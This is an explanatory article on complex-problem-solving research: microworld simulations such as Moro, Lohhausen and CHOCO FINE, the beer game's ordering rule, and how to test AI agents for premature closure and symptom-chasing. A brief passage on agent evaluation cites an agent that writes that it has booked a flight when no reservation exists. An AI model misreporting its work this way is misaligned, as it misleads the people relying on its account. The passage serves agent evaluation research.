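# Testing AI agents for premature closure and symptom-chasing in complex system management

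## What is a microworld, and which failures is it used to show?

A microworld is a computer simulation of a system with many linked variables, such as a town, a company or a burning forest, which a person or an AI agent has to manage over time. Psychologists have used microworlds since the 1970s, and a research field called complex problem solving grew up around them. It studies how people manage systems that are interconnected, changing and partly hidden, and where the manager's goals conflict. Some failures recur across very different simulations. People accept an explanation too early, treat the visible effects of a problem instead of its cause, or keep to a belief or plan after the evidence contradicts it. Language models now manage systems with many of the same features, and researchers have begun to look for the same failures in the models.

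A session in a microworld runs as a loop. *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) describes experiments in which participants read a few pages of instructions, took on a role such as chief executive or fire commander, looked up information, planned, and made decisions. The program then worked out the consequences, added events of its own, and produced a new situation for the participants to deal with. A log file recorded every decision. Researchers can also study error in real disasters, but an investigator who works backwards from a known bad ending easily sees a wrong turn that nobody could have seen at the time. In a microworld, the observer watches people decide before the outcome is known, and can put many people in the same situation.

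Microworlds pose a different kind of problem from the puzzles that psychologists used earlier. *Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017) gives the example of a false sum in matchsticks, IV = III + III, which the player must correct by moving one stick to make VI = III + III. The starting point, the permitted moves and the goal are all clear in this puzzle, whereas all three are unclear to a mayor told to make a town better off.

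Dörner and Funke list five features that make a problem complex. It has many variables. The variables depend on one another, as when opening the cold tap in the kitchen of an old house scalds whoever is in the shower. The situation changes even when no one intervenes, as a garden fills with weeds while its owner is on holiday. Part of the situation is hidden ("intransparency"), as worn brake pads are from a driver. Finally, the goals conflict ("polytely"), as when a parent wants both a higher income and more evenings at home.

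The number of variables in a system is a poor guide to how hard it is to manage. *Complex Problem Solving and Dynamic Decision Making* (Gonzalez, 2025) separates structural complexity, which grows with the number of elements, from dynamic complexity, which comes from how choices affect one another over time and from the delay before their effects appear. A task with few elements can still have difficult dynamics. Early microworlds ranged from about 20 variables to about 2,000, and psychologists still dispute how small a simulation can be while testing the same ability.

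### Stocks, flows, delays and side effects

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like the water in a bathtub or the goods in a warehouse. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains. The bookkeeping takes one line:

stock at the next step = stock now + inflow − outflow

The water level in a bath is still easy to misjudge. If someone turns the tap halfway down, the water keeps rising as long as more comes in than drains away.

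A delay is the time between an action and its visible effect. In a shower with a long pipe, the bather turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further, and then gets the heat of both turns at once. Gonzalez reports that people are generally poor at handling systems with long delays. A side effect is a change that an action causes besides the intended one. In Dörner and Güss's experiments, one team drilled wells and sprayed against cattle disease. The herd then grew, ate all the grass and ruined the pasture.

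Side effects of this kind can return as a new problem for the person who caused them, in a loop that engineers call feedback. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) lists feedback, stocks and flows, time delays and nonlinearity (effects out of proportion to their causes) among the concepts that anyone must master to understand complex systems. Sterman warns that people who lack these concepts cause their persistent problems as well as failing to solve them.

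### The six steps of problem solving

Dörner and Güss divide the work of managing such a system into six steps, which earlier theories also contain under slightly different names.

1. Identify the problem, which begins with noticing that there is one.
2. Set goals, make vague ones concrete and balance those that conflict.
3. Gather information and organise it into a mental model of the situation.
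4. Explain and predict: think about possible causes and likely developments.
5. Plan and act, after comparing possible courses of action.
6. Evaluate what the action did, and change the approach if necessary.

People return to earlier steps as the situation demands, rather than going through them all once in order, and they can go wrong at any step. Dörner and Güss sorted 24 errors by step. Like ethnographers, they recorded the errors they saw, but they did not measure how often each occurred. Several of the 24 are clear instances of premature closure, symptom-chasing or persistence against evidence, though none is called by those names.

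### Premature closure

Premature closure means accepting an explanation before gathering or using the evidence that would distinguish it from other explanations. It falls between the third and fourth steps.

The term "premature closure" comes from research on medical diagnosis. *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning* (Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini, 1985) asked physicians, residents and medical students to draw up complete problem lists from three case abstracts. Premature closure was frequent, raters agreed well on where it occurred, and it seemed as common among the physicians as among the students. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 cases of diagnostic error and found that premature closure was the most common cause. Because the study included only cases with errors, it cannot show how often doctors stop early and are right.

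*Cognitive bias*, an article for clinicians, gives a standard example of premature closure. A 75-year-old man has rectal bleeding, weight loss and a change in his bowel movements. A junior clinician finds a small haemorrhoid, which would explain the bleeding but not the weight loss. Bowel cancer would explain all three symptoms. A colonoscopy is a discriminating test in this case, meaning an observation whose result depends on which of two explanations is true. A clinician who sends the man home without one has closed prematurely, even if the haemorrhoid turns out to be the whole explanation, because they settled on a diagnosis before testing it.

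Researchers long inferred premature closure from wrong or incomplete answers. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe it directly. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some with a conspicuous but misleading finding at the beginning, some with it at the end and some without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, mean accuracy was 0.27 without the misleading finding, 0.17 when it came late and 0.11 when it came early. Only the early finding made the students read significantly faster, at 0.44 seconds per word against 0.49. They may have read faster because they had already decided and were skimming the rest or, as Al Essa and colleagues concede, because they were still looking, but only for confirmation. The instructions also told students to work quickly and said that first impressions are often right,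 which may have enlarged the effect.

Researchers disagree about what causes the failure. Graber and colleagues found that faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon in their cases. Al Essa and colleagues suspect that knowledge matters a good deal, especially knowledge of the findings that distinguish similar diseases. They cite experiments in which doctors with that knowledge resisted the misleading clue.

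Closure is premature when a manager settles on an explanation before gathering the evidence that separates it from the other plausible ones. This is less than all the evidence, which is impossible to collect in a complex system. Dörner and Güss count trying to collect everything as an error of its own, and report that some groups with three hours for a simulation made no decisions in the first 90 minutes.

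### Symptom-chasing

Symptom-chasing means acting repeatedly on the visible effects of a problem without fixing its cause. It shows in people's actions at the fifth step, but often results from their failure to look for a cause at the fourth. After a bad month, one team running a simulated chocolate company reasoned that it should produce less because it had sold nothing. Dörner and Güss class this as a failure to analyse causes. Producing less reduces the stock of unsold chocolate, so the team seems to be in control, but it still doesn't know why customers stopped buying.

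In *The Logic of Failure*, Dörner (1997) uses the related term "repair service" behaviour when discussing how managers set goals. A manager whose only aim is to make things better has no way to rank problems, and so fixes whatever is most obviously broken that day. The book also distinguishes critical variables from indicator variables, which Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the logic of failure* (2016) list among the features of complex systems. A critical variable influences many others. An indicator mostly reflects the state of the others, as a thermometer reading reflects a fever, so changing it directly does not fix the underlying problem.

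Treating a symptom is often the right first move. An engineer might restart a crashed server so that customers can get back in, and then look for the fault. Treating the symptom becomes symptom-chasing when the server crashes every night and all the engineer does is restart it.

### Persistence against evidence

Persistence against evidence means keeping a belief or a plan despite observations that count against it. It belongs mainly to the sixth step, evaluation. Another team at the chocolate company advertised its products as modern, then commissioned market research and learned that customers did not much care about modernity. The team did not change the advertising. Dörner and Güss put this case under information gathering, because the team had the finding and failed to take it in. The case fits either step, since people evaluate a plan by gathering information about it.

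*Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, a medical review, distinguishes anchoring, where a doctor latches onto an early feature and refuses to reconsider its importance, from confirmation bias, where a doctor ignores evidence against the initial diagnosis. Both count as persistence against evidence. Dörner and Güss describe a related error, "ballistic action", named after a cannonball, which nobody can steer once it is fired. In their example, a team paid for a campaign to change a tribe's diet and never checked the result. This isn't persistence against evidence, because the team had no contrary evidence to ignore.

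Not every refusal to change course is premature closure. A single noisy reading is weak evidence, and if effects take three months to appear, a remedy that has shown no effect after one month may be working. Whether someone has persisted against evidence depends on how much that evidence should have counted, which can be hard to determine in a system with delays.

### One case, three failures

A third episode from the chocolate company helps distinguish premature closure from the other failures. The team saw high demand for nut chocolate, enough production to meet it, and low sales, and concluded that the dealers had gone to a competitor with a better offer. In fact the factory had made nut chocolate only in the second half of the month, so for two weeks there had been none to sell. The production table showed this plainly, but the team accepted its own explanation without noticing.

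If the team had gone on to cut its prices month after month to win the dealers back, without changing the production schedule, it would have been chasing a symptom. If a member had then read the two empty weeks aloud from the table and the team had still blamed the competitor, it would have persisted against evidence.

Each failure can also occur without the others. A team might know that the schedule is at fault but keep cutting prices because rescheduling six machines is tedious. Another team might check every table, reach a well-supported explanation, and still hold it a year later when the market has changed. A third team that blamed the competitor in May, but read the table in June and moved production forward, would have closed too early and then recovered.

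### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

In the simplest definition, from Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation*, an AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop on its own. It takes many steps toward a goal, using tools such as a search engine, a command line or a shop's ordering system. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and passes the result of each action back to it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together. The distinction matters particularly for persistence, because the model may hold to a refuted explanation simply because the harness dropped the refutation to save space.

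A trajectory is the full record of what an agent saw, wrote and did in one run. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. In diagnosis, a system can also recover even though the agent never understood what was wrong. Dörner and Funke similarly argue that a person's detours and errors along the way can reveal more about their ability than the final result.

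An AI agent reads, decides and acts in a loop, much as a person does in a microworld session, so the old experiments can be reused with little change in form. These experiments were less useful when most tests asked a model one question and graded one answer, because there were no later steps for a mistaken explanation to affect. Agents now manage servers, run shops and carry out experiments. They change the system they are trying to understand, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

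Studies from 2026 contain signs of all these failures, though none was a classic microworld experiment. *AgentGym2* (July 2026), a benchmark, describes an agent that relied on its memory without checking it during a web research task and, after several rounds, concluded that its wrong first answer met every condition. *ComplexMCP* (May 2026) tested agents on large sets of interdependent tools and found that the agents had trouble reconciling their plans with a changing environment.

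The most direct comparison with people comes from *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026), a study of ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the player has to discover. One participant believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking its endpoint was enough and dropped the first explanation. The study recorded 15 wrong conclusions of this kind in 144 human trajectories, and the players later corrected 11 of them (73%). In 119 trajectories from language models with a harness, it recorded 593, and the agents corrected 451 (76%). The raw counts are hard to compare because people who think aloud do not voice every change of mind. The correction rates also need caution because the AI trajectories all came from successful runs, and an agent that never gives up a wrong idea about the rules is less likely to finish the game.

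## What did people do when put in charge of simulated towns, tribes and companies?

Dietrich Dörner, a German psychologist, was among the researchers who first put people in charge of simulated societies in the 1970s. Funke (2004), who reviewed the field in *Komplexes Problemlösen*, thinks it no accident that the oil crisis and *The Limits to Growth*, a report on finite resources, date from the same years. Dörner wanted to know how people think when a situation is complicated, obscure and changing fast. In his lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, Dörner (1983) said he studied this with games because politicians dislike psychologists watching them work and their biographies have gaps. He added that citizens who write to newspapers about politics mostly believe they could do the job much better if given the chance, and his group's games let people try it in a simulated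 society.

### Tanaland and Lohhausen

In Tanaland, which Dörner and Reither published in 1978, the player ruled a simulated developing country with 54 variables, by Funke's count. According to the blog Leadership Reverie (2022), life expectancy and the birth rate rose at first, but then the population outgrew its food supply and famine followed. Dörner attributed the famine to the food supply growing linearly, by a similar amount each year, while the population grew exponentially, by a similar percentage each year.

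An invented example shows why a ruler might miss the danger. Suppose a country has 500 people and enough food for 1,000. Every year it adds food for another 100, and the population grows by 10%. A ruler who watches only the surplus sees it grow for eight years, until the country could feed 728 more people than it has. Then the surplus shrinks, slowly at first, and in year 19 there is too little food.

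Participants ran Lohhausen, a small simulated town with more than 2,000 variables, for ten simulated years in eight two-hour sessions. Buchner (1995) describes the procedure in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*. The experimenters kept the goal deliberately vague, telling participants only to make sure that the town prospered. Participants could change taxes, housing policy, working conditions and much else. They told an experimenter what to do instead of using the computer themselves, and learned about the town by asking questions. The experimenter tried to answer each question at the level of detail in which it was asked, so a participant who asked a general question got a general answer.

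The instructions mixed large problems with small ones. Many young people had no work, transport links to the surrounding area were poor, and the swimming pool needed new tiles. Some participants ran the town well and others badly. Dörner showed the Berlin audience the records of one of each, code-named Konrad and Marcus. Curves showed the town's capital, production, unemployment, the number of people looking for a home, and the residents' satisfaction.

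Dörner also reported that unsuccessful players were significantly more prone to aggression and flight. Across games, some threatened to execute workers for sabotage when factory output fell, and one kind of player turned a village into a forced-labour camp. Others developed headaches, forgot appointments, or wanted to discuss the purpose of the experiment instead of governing.

### How a good deed ruins the Moros

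The Moros are a simulated tribe of about 500 semi-nomads at the southern edge of the Sahel, who live on millet and cattle. In the game, as Dörner and Güss describe it, the player reads three pages of instructions and then works as a development aid assistant for 20 simulated years. An experimenter answers questions about 45 variables, including rainfall, the birth rate, the groundwater level and the number of tsetse flies, which endanger the cattle. The program recognises 25 actions, but the player has to think of them without a list. The player's money is a loan, so the player also has to earn some.

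The instructions mention that the Moros have too little water and that the flies are multiplying. The team whose wells and spraying ruined the pasture had acted on both complaints at once, without discussing goals or a strategy. The damage builds up in this way:

1. The team drills deep wells and hires a company to spray insecticide. Both measures do what the team wants: the cattle have more water and less disease.
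2. The herd grows. For the moment the Moros are better off, and the team appears to have succeeded.
3. A larger herd eats more grass. Grass consumption is not among the things a player notices at once, and nobody complains about it yet.
4. The cattle begin to eat grass faster than it grows back. From this point the pasture shrinks even if the herd stays the same size.
5. The herd destroys the vegetation, which cannot recover. The animals that the wells and the spraying saved now have nothing to eat.

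The wells can cause a second disaster in a similar way. Heavy use drains the stock of groundwater. If the team has built up a herd that depends on the wells, a falling water level threatens the whole herd.

The thirst and disease that the team removed had also kept the herd small enough for the pasture. Drilling was reasonable, but the team then had to limit the herd by selling or slaughtering cattle. They could have found this out by asking about the pasture from time to time. Disasters in Moro develop very slowly, so a player who checks has years to react.

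Another team made the reverse mistake with the flies. After a year of spraying, it counted about 30,500 hives, up from about 30,000, concluded that the insecticide did nothing, and stopped. The fly population then shot up, with catastrophic results for the cattle. Without the spraying, the number would have risen in the first year too. The team was willing to change course in response to evidence, but it misread the evidence by comparing the count with the previous year's instead of with what it would have been without spraying.

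A third team calculated that 1,000 cattle would be more than enough for the Moros, who slaughtered 150 a year, because a herd that size growing by 25% a year would produce 250 young. The team sold the rest of the herd and made good money at first. But a herd of young animals does not grow by 25%, sleeping sickness kills some of the cattle, and a growing tribe eats more of them. The herd collapsed, and the team had to spend heavily to rebuild it to the roughly 2,800 animals it needed.

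### A chocolate company and a forest fire

In CHOCO FINE, the player is chief executive of a chocolate maker in Vienna for 12 to 24 simulated months, with the clear goal of increasing profit and market share. Six machines make eight kinds of chocolate, six manufacturers compete in 23 city districts, and the player can order market research on customers, products and rivals. Most of the information is available, but the game is difficult because there is far too much of it.

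WINFIRE lasts about 15 minutes. The player commands fire engines and helicopters to protect towns and forest from fires that break out in unknown places and spread with the wind. The simulation has only about 30 variables, but they change quickly, and more forest burns while the player stops to think.

| Simulation | Player's role | Variables | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaland | Ruler of a developing country | 54 | Population outgrows food |
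| Lohhausen | Head of a small town | More than 2,000 | Vague goal, huge number of connections |
| Moro | Adviser to a tribe | 65 | Keeping people, cattle, pasture and water in balance |
| CHOCO FINE | Chief executive | More than 1,000 | Too much information |
| WINFIRE | Fire commander | 30 | Speed |

The counts are rough. Funke gives Moro 49 variables where Dörner and Güss give 65, and programmers have rewritten the game at least once.

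Dörner and Güss drew their 24 errors from watching people play three simulations, Moro, CHOCO FINE (a chocolate company) and WINFIRE (firefighting). During training courses, 75 German and Austrian managers played Moro or CHOCO FINE in groups. A further 114 German and American students played Moro alone, and 535 students from Brazil, Germany, India, the Philippines and the United States played WINFIRE alone while thinking aloud.

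### Explanations that came too soon

One team at the chocolate company looked into its poor sales and correctly concluded that customers were placing too few orders. The team took steps to increase demand, and sales rose. When sales of one product fell again some time later, the team repeated those steps, but they had no effect because the company now had too few sales representatives. One member explained that nobody had looked into the second drop because the team already knew how sales worked.

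This is premature closure, even though the explanation had held up when tested in an earlier, different situation. Weak demand and a shortage of sales staff both lead to low sales, so the team could not tell from the sales figures which problem it had. It could have told from the number of representatives, which was easy to look up. Dörner and Güss call this error overgeneralisation of a successful plan. It is hard for a team to notice because the plan's earlier success is a real reason to trust it.

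Other teams settled on explanations without testing them. Bitter chocolate was selling very well, and one team raised its price on the theory that people who really want something will pay more for it. But the low price was one of the main reasons people bought it, and the company earned less. Another team saw that its rival Vienna Style did well with milk chocolate and changed its own recipe to match. Vienna Style sold to fashionable young professionals, who had no interest in CHOCO FINE, and CHOCO FINE's existing customers disliked the new chocolate.

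In both cases the teams could easily have checked the customer profiles. They found out whether they were right only when the sales figures came in, and by then they had lost a month's business.

### The repair service

Some players in Lohhausen showed repair-service behaviour, in which a manager without clear priorities fixes whatever is most obviously broken. Dörner reported that these players took up one conspicuous problem and dropped it as soon as a more conspicuous one appeared. Others arrived at priorities by working out what a better town would consist of.

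Dörner measured how much players changed their areas of work from one session to the next. For each session, the researchers recorded how a player's decisions were spread over different areas of town life, then correlated that pattern with the next session's. The correlations were fairly high for successful players, who changed their areas of work only moderately, and low for unsuccessful ones.

The measure has two weaknesses as evidence that jumping between problems causes failure. A town in trouble produces more emergencies, so bad results could also cause the jumping. And a player can produce a high correlation either by pursuing a sensible priority or by stubbornly repeating a useless action.

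The later list of 24 errors does not include repair-service behaviour, though the Moro team that went straight from the complaints to the wells comes close to it. Two other errors on the list show what happens when players do not weigh one problem against another. A group at the chocolate company saw a slight drop in sales of milk chocolate and discussed giving up the product, although sales in any market go up and down a little. A fire commander decided to deal with one fire first, sent engines and helicopters to it, and had trees cut down around it. Meanwhile, two other fires spread towards the cities, and one grew too big to control. A repair-service player would have run between all three fires, but also without asking which mattered most.

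### Evidence that made no difference

Dörner and Güss describe a team that kept talking about Vienna Style as the market leader, even though a pie chart on the marketing screen clearly showed that another competitor, Cocoabury, had overtaken it. Cocoabury had cut its prices and was expanding in the poorer districts. Dörner and Güss call this a denial of reality and suspect that the team was afraid of a problem it could not handle.

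It is hard for an observer to tell whether a team has seen the chart and refuses to believe it, which is persisting against evidence, or has never looked at it properly, which is carelessness. In both cases the team keeps discussing the wrong competitor. The team that kept advertising its chocolate as modern is a clearer case of persisting against evidence, because it had ordered the market research that counted against the campaign.

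Groups can also drop a contrary view for social reasons. Three members of one team had quarrelled about strategy and made peace by agreeing to follow the majority. When one of them later made a very good proposal for an advertising campaign and insisted on it, another complained that the quarrel was starting again. The dissenter gave up, and the team made a bad decision.

Better-controlled evidence comes from an experiment by Beckmann, which Buchner reports. All participants worked with the same equations, which linked three inputs to three outputs. Some saw an abstract machine with dials and gauges, while others saw a cherry tree, whose water, light and warmth they could adjust to influence the cherries, leaves and insects. The participants with the machine learned how it worked, but those with the tree learned nothing. Buchner interprets this as people holding on to the ideas about trees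 they brought with them, although they kept seeing the same information that the other group learned from.

### Groups that would not begin

The groups that let 90 minutes of a three-hour session pass without a decision made the opposite error. They had 24 simulated months to look after the Moros, and they were still collecting information. Groups running the chocolate company similarly copied out tables and started calculations.

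Most of the information in such a system is irrelevant to what needs doing. Dörner and Güss add that what happens next in a complex system depends on how things have been developing, and there are no data on that at the start of a game. Seasonal changes in chocolate sales, for example, become visible only as the months go by. A group that tries to understand the system before letting time move on will therefore lack some of the information it needs.

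The amount of detail can also be wrong. Knowing where in Vienna the company sells most and least is useful because the group can then compare the customers in those areas, but sales figures for every product in all 23 districts are more than anyone can combine into an overall picture. One team wrote a detailed production and sales strategy with medium-term and long-term goals, but could not use it because events in the simulation took a different course. Dörner and Güss think such work appeals to people partly because taking notes and planning make them feel competent and carry no risk of failure.

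### When acting early makes sense

Premature closure and endless analysis are both errors, so a player who acts on partial evidence may be doing the right thing. Dörner and Güss recommend "muddling through", a term from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, for the chocolate company. The player takes a step, watches what happens and learns from it. Dörner and Güss also defend simple generalisations, such as "customers who leave will never come back", as long as the player remembers that they may be false. In a group, such a bold claim can provoke objections that lead to a better one.

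A player can therefore act on an explanation without accepting it. The team that raised the price of bitter chocolate could have presented the increase as a one-month trial, with a plan to reverse it if sales fell. The team would still have raised the price on the first day, but it would have learned more from doing so.

How much evidence a player should gather before acting depends on how much harm delay does and whether the player can undo the action. In WINFIRE, waiting has bad consequences. Some participants saw no fire at the start and left their engines where they were instead of spreading them out near the towns. A player who raises the price of chocolate can lower it again next month, although some customers may have left. Overgrazed pasture in Moro does not recover, so players have much more reason to ask a few more questions before enlarging the herd. Dörner and Güss would accept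 the Moro team's rush into action only under extreme time pressure, when everything would otherwise be lost.

### What better players did

Successful players in Lohhausen made more decisions than unsuccessful ones, both overall and for each goal. To end a housing shortage, for example, they might combine building with measures to finance it, while a weaker player would take one isolated step. They worked on more problems at once, yet their decisions fitted together better. They tended to make these decisions together at the end of a session.

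At first the two groups asked questions in the same way. Later the successful players asked fewer but more detailed questions. They also often repeated the answer in their own words. When told that 353 apprentices had no training place, for example, they would say to themselves that 353 school leavers were therefore without one. They stayed with a subject longer and came back to it after a digression, whereas the weaker players moved quickly between subjects or got absorbed in a detail. The successful players also stopped work more often to ask whether their approach was any good.

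*The Logic of Failure Response*, a post on a university course blog, summarises what Dörner's book reports about a simulated town called Greenvale. The good participants made more decisions, asked "why" more than "what", considered how a decision would affect other parts of society, and reflected on their own behaviour. Greenvale is almost certainly Lohhausen renamed for English readers, since in both a participant runs a small town for ten years and some participants receive training, so it would be a mistake to count this as a second study with the same result.

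Dörner compared the best players with the worst, which makes the differences easy to see but leaves out everyone in between. The comparison also cannot show whether the players' behavior caused their results or the reverse, since someone whose town is flourishing has more time to reflect.

Putz-Osterloh compared seven professors of economics and business with 30 students on Moro and on a simulated tailor's shop. The professors did better on both. They gathered no more information than the students but used it better. Funke objects that the professors were in their forties and the students about 22 on average, so general life experience could explain the result. In a second study, Putz-Osterloh and Lemme compared economics students with other students of similar age and test intelligence. The groups still differed on both kinds of simulation, and they traced the difference to strategy, especially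 whether people varied conditions systematically. Someone who changes one thing at a time can see which change had which effect, and can therefore test one explanation against another.

To change people's attitude to the task, Hesse, Spies and Lüer told one group controlling a simulated epidemic in a small town that the disease was smallpox, and another that it was influenza. Buchner reports that the smallpox group felt more involved, took more time and controlled the disease better. The most involved participants analysed more, reflected more on what they were doing and understood the system better. Since the simulation was identical except for the name of the disease, the higher stakes must have caused the improvement. The same person may therefore think more carefully about the same system when the consequences seem more serious.

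### What training changed

If good players reflect on their goals and on the links between variables, teaching everyone to do so might help. Dörner tested this in Greenvale, according to a passage of *The Logic of Failure* quoted on the blog Isegoria. The researchers divided the participants into three groups. The strategy group learned about systems, positive and negative feedback, critical variables, and the benefits of setting goals and priorities. The tactics group learned Zangemeister efficiency analysis, a formal decision procedure that scores each option against weighted goals. The control group received vaguely defined training in "creative thinking".

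After several weeks of play, the strategy and tactics groups rated their training as moderately helpful, while the control group rated its own as very little help, a statistically significant difference. The three groups did not differ in how well they ran the town. Dörner concluded that the participants had gained "verbal intelligence", meaning they could talk about their problems more fluently but not solve them any better.

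The British psychologist Donald Broadbent had found the reverse in a study where participants controlled a simple city transport system by setting the time between buses and the price of parking. They controlled it satisfactorily but could not answer questions about how it worked. Broadbent and colleagues took this as a sign of two kinds of learning. Funke favours the simpler explanation that people who control a system well keep it close to the target and so see little of how it behaves elsewhere. Either way, how well players explain a system is an unreliable guide to how well they can run it.

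Later attempts at training had more success. Dörner and Güss cite a study that taught participants to analyse the situation, look for conflicting or missing information, consider alternatives, and judge whether they needed to think further before deciding. In another, participants reflected on their own decisions. The trained group in both studies made fewer errors and performed better than a control group. Hermida and Güss briefly explained some of the 24 errors to people before they played WINFIRE or CHOCO FINE, which improved their performance in both games.

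The Greenvale result may still hold, because the later tasks are different and running a town for several weeks may demand more than a short lesson can supply. However, a finding of no difference proves little if a study is too small to detect one, as Funke points out about other null results in this field. The later studies suggest that making people question their own decisions helps, but Dörner and Güss warn against handing out lists of errors as rules. For example, "search for missing information" is good advice for the team with too few sales representatives but bad advice for the groups that had already spent 90 minutes searching.

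### How much the observations can prove

Dörner and Güss made the observations themselves, took notes, and chose one example to illustrate each error. They give no frequencies, so a reader cannot tell whether one team in three or one in fifty makes a given error, or whether managers make it more often than students.

The examples are also less varied than the list of participants suggests. Fourteen of the 24 come from CHOCO FINE, the chocolate company, five from Moro, four from WINFIRE, and one from groups in both CHOCO FINE and Moro. Only the managers played CHOCO FINE, and the Moro examples concern teams, while the students played alone, so most of the examples describe managers on training courses. The 535 students who fought fires in WINFIRE, by far the largest group, account for only four. A separate study by Güss, Tuason and Orduña did assess errors in WINFIRE, and found that they became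 less frequent over time and that people who made more of them did worse.

Buchner calls some of the research in this tradition "deficit oriented", because the researchers believed they could learn more from people who failed than from people who succeeded. Researchers who look for failures will find them, but judging those failures is harder. The mathematical properties of the large simulations are mostly unknown, and nobody can calculate the best possible decision in Lohhausen to compare with a player's choice. Some things would also have gone wrong whoever was playing, and Funke argues that researchers should separate the changes a system undergoes by itself from those for which the player is responsible.

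Most participants, Funke adds, were beginners who played once. A real mayor has years to learn the job, while a student who has never run anything gets a few pages of instructions. The programs can also mislead people who reason well. In the simulated tailor's shop, a player might sensibly expect the price of cloth to depend on demand, sales to vary with the season, and workers to limit how far wages can be cut. The programmer left out all three effects, so a player who knows how businesses work may do badly.

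## How do people and AI agents handle delays in a simulated supply chain?

The beer game is much smaller than Dörner's simulated towns and tribes. Each player chooses one number a week, and a simple formula performs well enough to serve as a benchmark. Teachers have used the game since the 1960s to show managers the effects of delays, and several research groups have now had AI agents play it.

### Four firms in a row

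Four players each run one firm in a beer supply chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor or a factory. Every week, a firm receives goods from its supplier and an order from its customer, ships what it can, and owes the rest as backlog. The player then decides how much to order from the supplier or, at the factory, how much to brew.

In the usual version, an order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the goods take another two weeks to arrive. Brewing takes three weeks. Each firm therefore always has a supply line of goods it has ordered but not yet received. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case of backlog costs $1, and the team tries to keep the total cost for all four firms low. The players cannot talk to one another. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and each of the others sees only the orders from the firm it supplies.

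Orders usually swing more with each step away from the customer, a pattern researchers call the bullwhip effect. A modest rise in sales can lead the factory to brew far too much beer and then stop brewing.

### Sterman's ordering rule

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; final version 1989) used the game as a controlled experiment. Customer demand rose only once, from four cases a week to eight, without warning to the players. Their orders still swung widely.

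Sterman proposed that players have three motives for ordering. They replace what they expect to sell, they correct the gap between the stock they have and the stock they want, and they try to keep enough goods on the way. In its usual form the rule is:

order = max(0, expected demand + α(S′ − inventory − β × supply line))

Inventory here means stock on hand minus backlog, so it can be negative. α is the share of a gap that the player tries to close in one week, and β is the share of the supply line that the player counts. S′ is the target, made up of the stock the player wants and the counted part of the supply line needed to maintain it:

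S′ = desired inventory + β × desired supply line

The "max" keeps orders from falling below zero, because players cannot send beer back. The rule describes how strongly different pressures push an order above or below expected demand. Sterman did not assume that players actually calculate it.

A player with a β of zero ignores orders that have not yet arrived, like the diner in Sterman's example who is still hungry, orders dinner again each time the waiter passes, and ends up with too many dinners. People don't usually make this mistake in restaurants, but many burn food on an electric cooker because they forget that the ring stays hot after they turn it off.

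*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) gives the average values for Sterman's players as α = 0.26, β = 0.34 and S′ = 17. The β value means that, on average, players ignored about two thirds of the goods already on the way when they placed orders.

Joo and colleagues measured the cost of such ordering by having a program with these average values run all four firms for 40 days, against 1,000 random sequences of customer demand. The chain cost 1,336 on average, compared with 594 for a chain that followed an "order-up-to" rule. That rule adds stock and supply line, subtracts the backlog, and orders enough to bring the result back to a fixed target, so it counts the whole supply line and orders the full shortfall at once. The comparison is rough because Sterman estimated the values from a game with weekly turns and different demand.

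### A worked example

Suppose a retailer has 12 cases in stock and wants to keep 12. Customers have long bought 4 a week, but from week 1 they buy 8. Goods arrive four weeks after the retailer orders them, and the supplier never runs out. The retailer expects demand to stay at 8, and α is 0.5. After each week's delivery, three weeks' orders are still on the way, so sales of 8 cases a week require a supply line of 24 cases.

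A retailer who counts the whole supply line (β = 1) has a target S′ of 12 + 24 = 36. In week 1, 4 cases arrive and 8 leave, leaving 8 in inventory and 12 on the way. The order is 8 + 0.5 × (36 − 8 − 12) = 16. In week 2, inventory falls to 4, but the 16 cases ordered in week 1 have joined the supply line, which now holds 24, so the order drops to 8 + 0.5 × (36 − 4 − 24) = 12.

A retailer who ignores the supply line (β = 0) has a target of only 12. The order in week 1 is 8 + 0.5 × (12 − 8) = 10. In week 2 it rises to 8 + 0.5 × (12 − 4) = 12, as if the retailer had never placed the first order.

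| Week | Inventory, β = 1 | Order, β = 1 | Inventory, β = 0 | Order, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| 4 | −4 | 9 | −4 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 8.5 | −2 | 15 |
| 8 | 11 | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| 11 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 0 |
| 18 | 12 | 8 | −8 | 18 |

(Values for β = 1 from week 8 onwards are rounded.)

For four weeks the two retailers have the same inventory, because nothing they order in week 1 can arrive before week 5. The one who counts the supply line orders a lot at once and then cuts back, even while the shelves are emptying. The other orders more each week as the shortage gets worse. These orders then arrive, and inventory climbs to 30 in week 11. That retailer orders nothing for three weeks, and by week 18 owes customers eight cases, twice as many as in the first shortage.

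With a β of one third, close to the average for Sterman's players, inventory would peak at about 20 in week 10. Counting part of the supply line reduces the overshoot but does not remove it.

Even the careful retailer's order jumps from 4 to 16 when demand rises from 4 to 8, because higher sales require more units in the supply line. Some amplification is therefore sensible, and a single large order is not by itself a sign of error. The other retailer's wholesaler has a much harder time because the orders it receives rise to 16, fall to zero and rise again to 18.

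### Why the shortage is only a symptom

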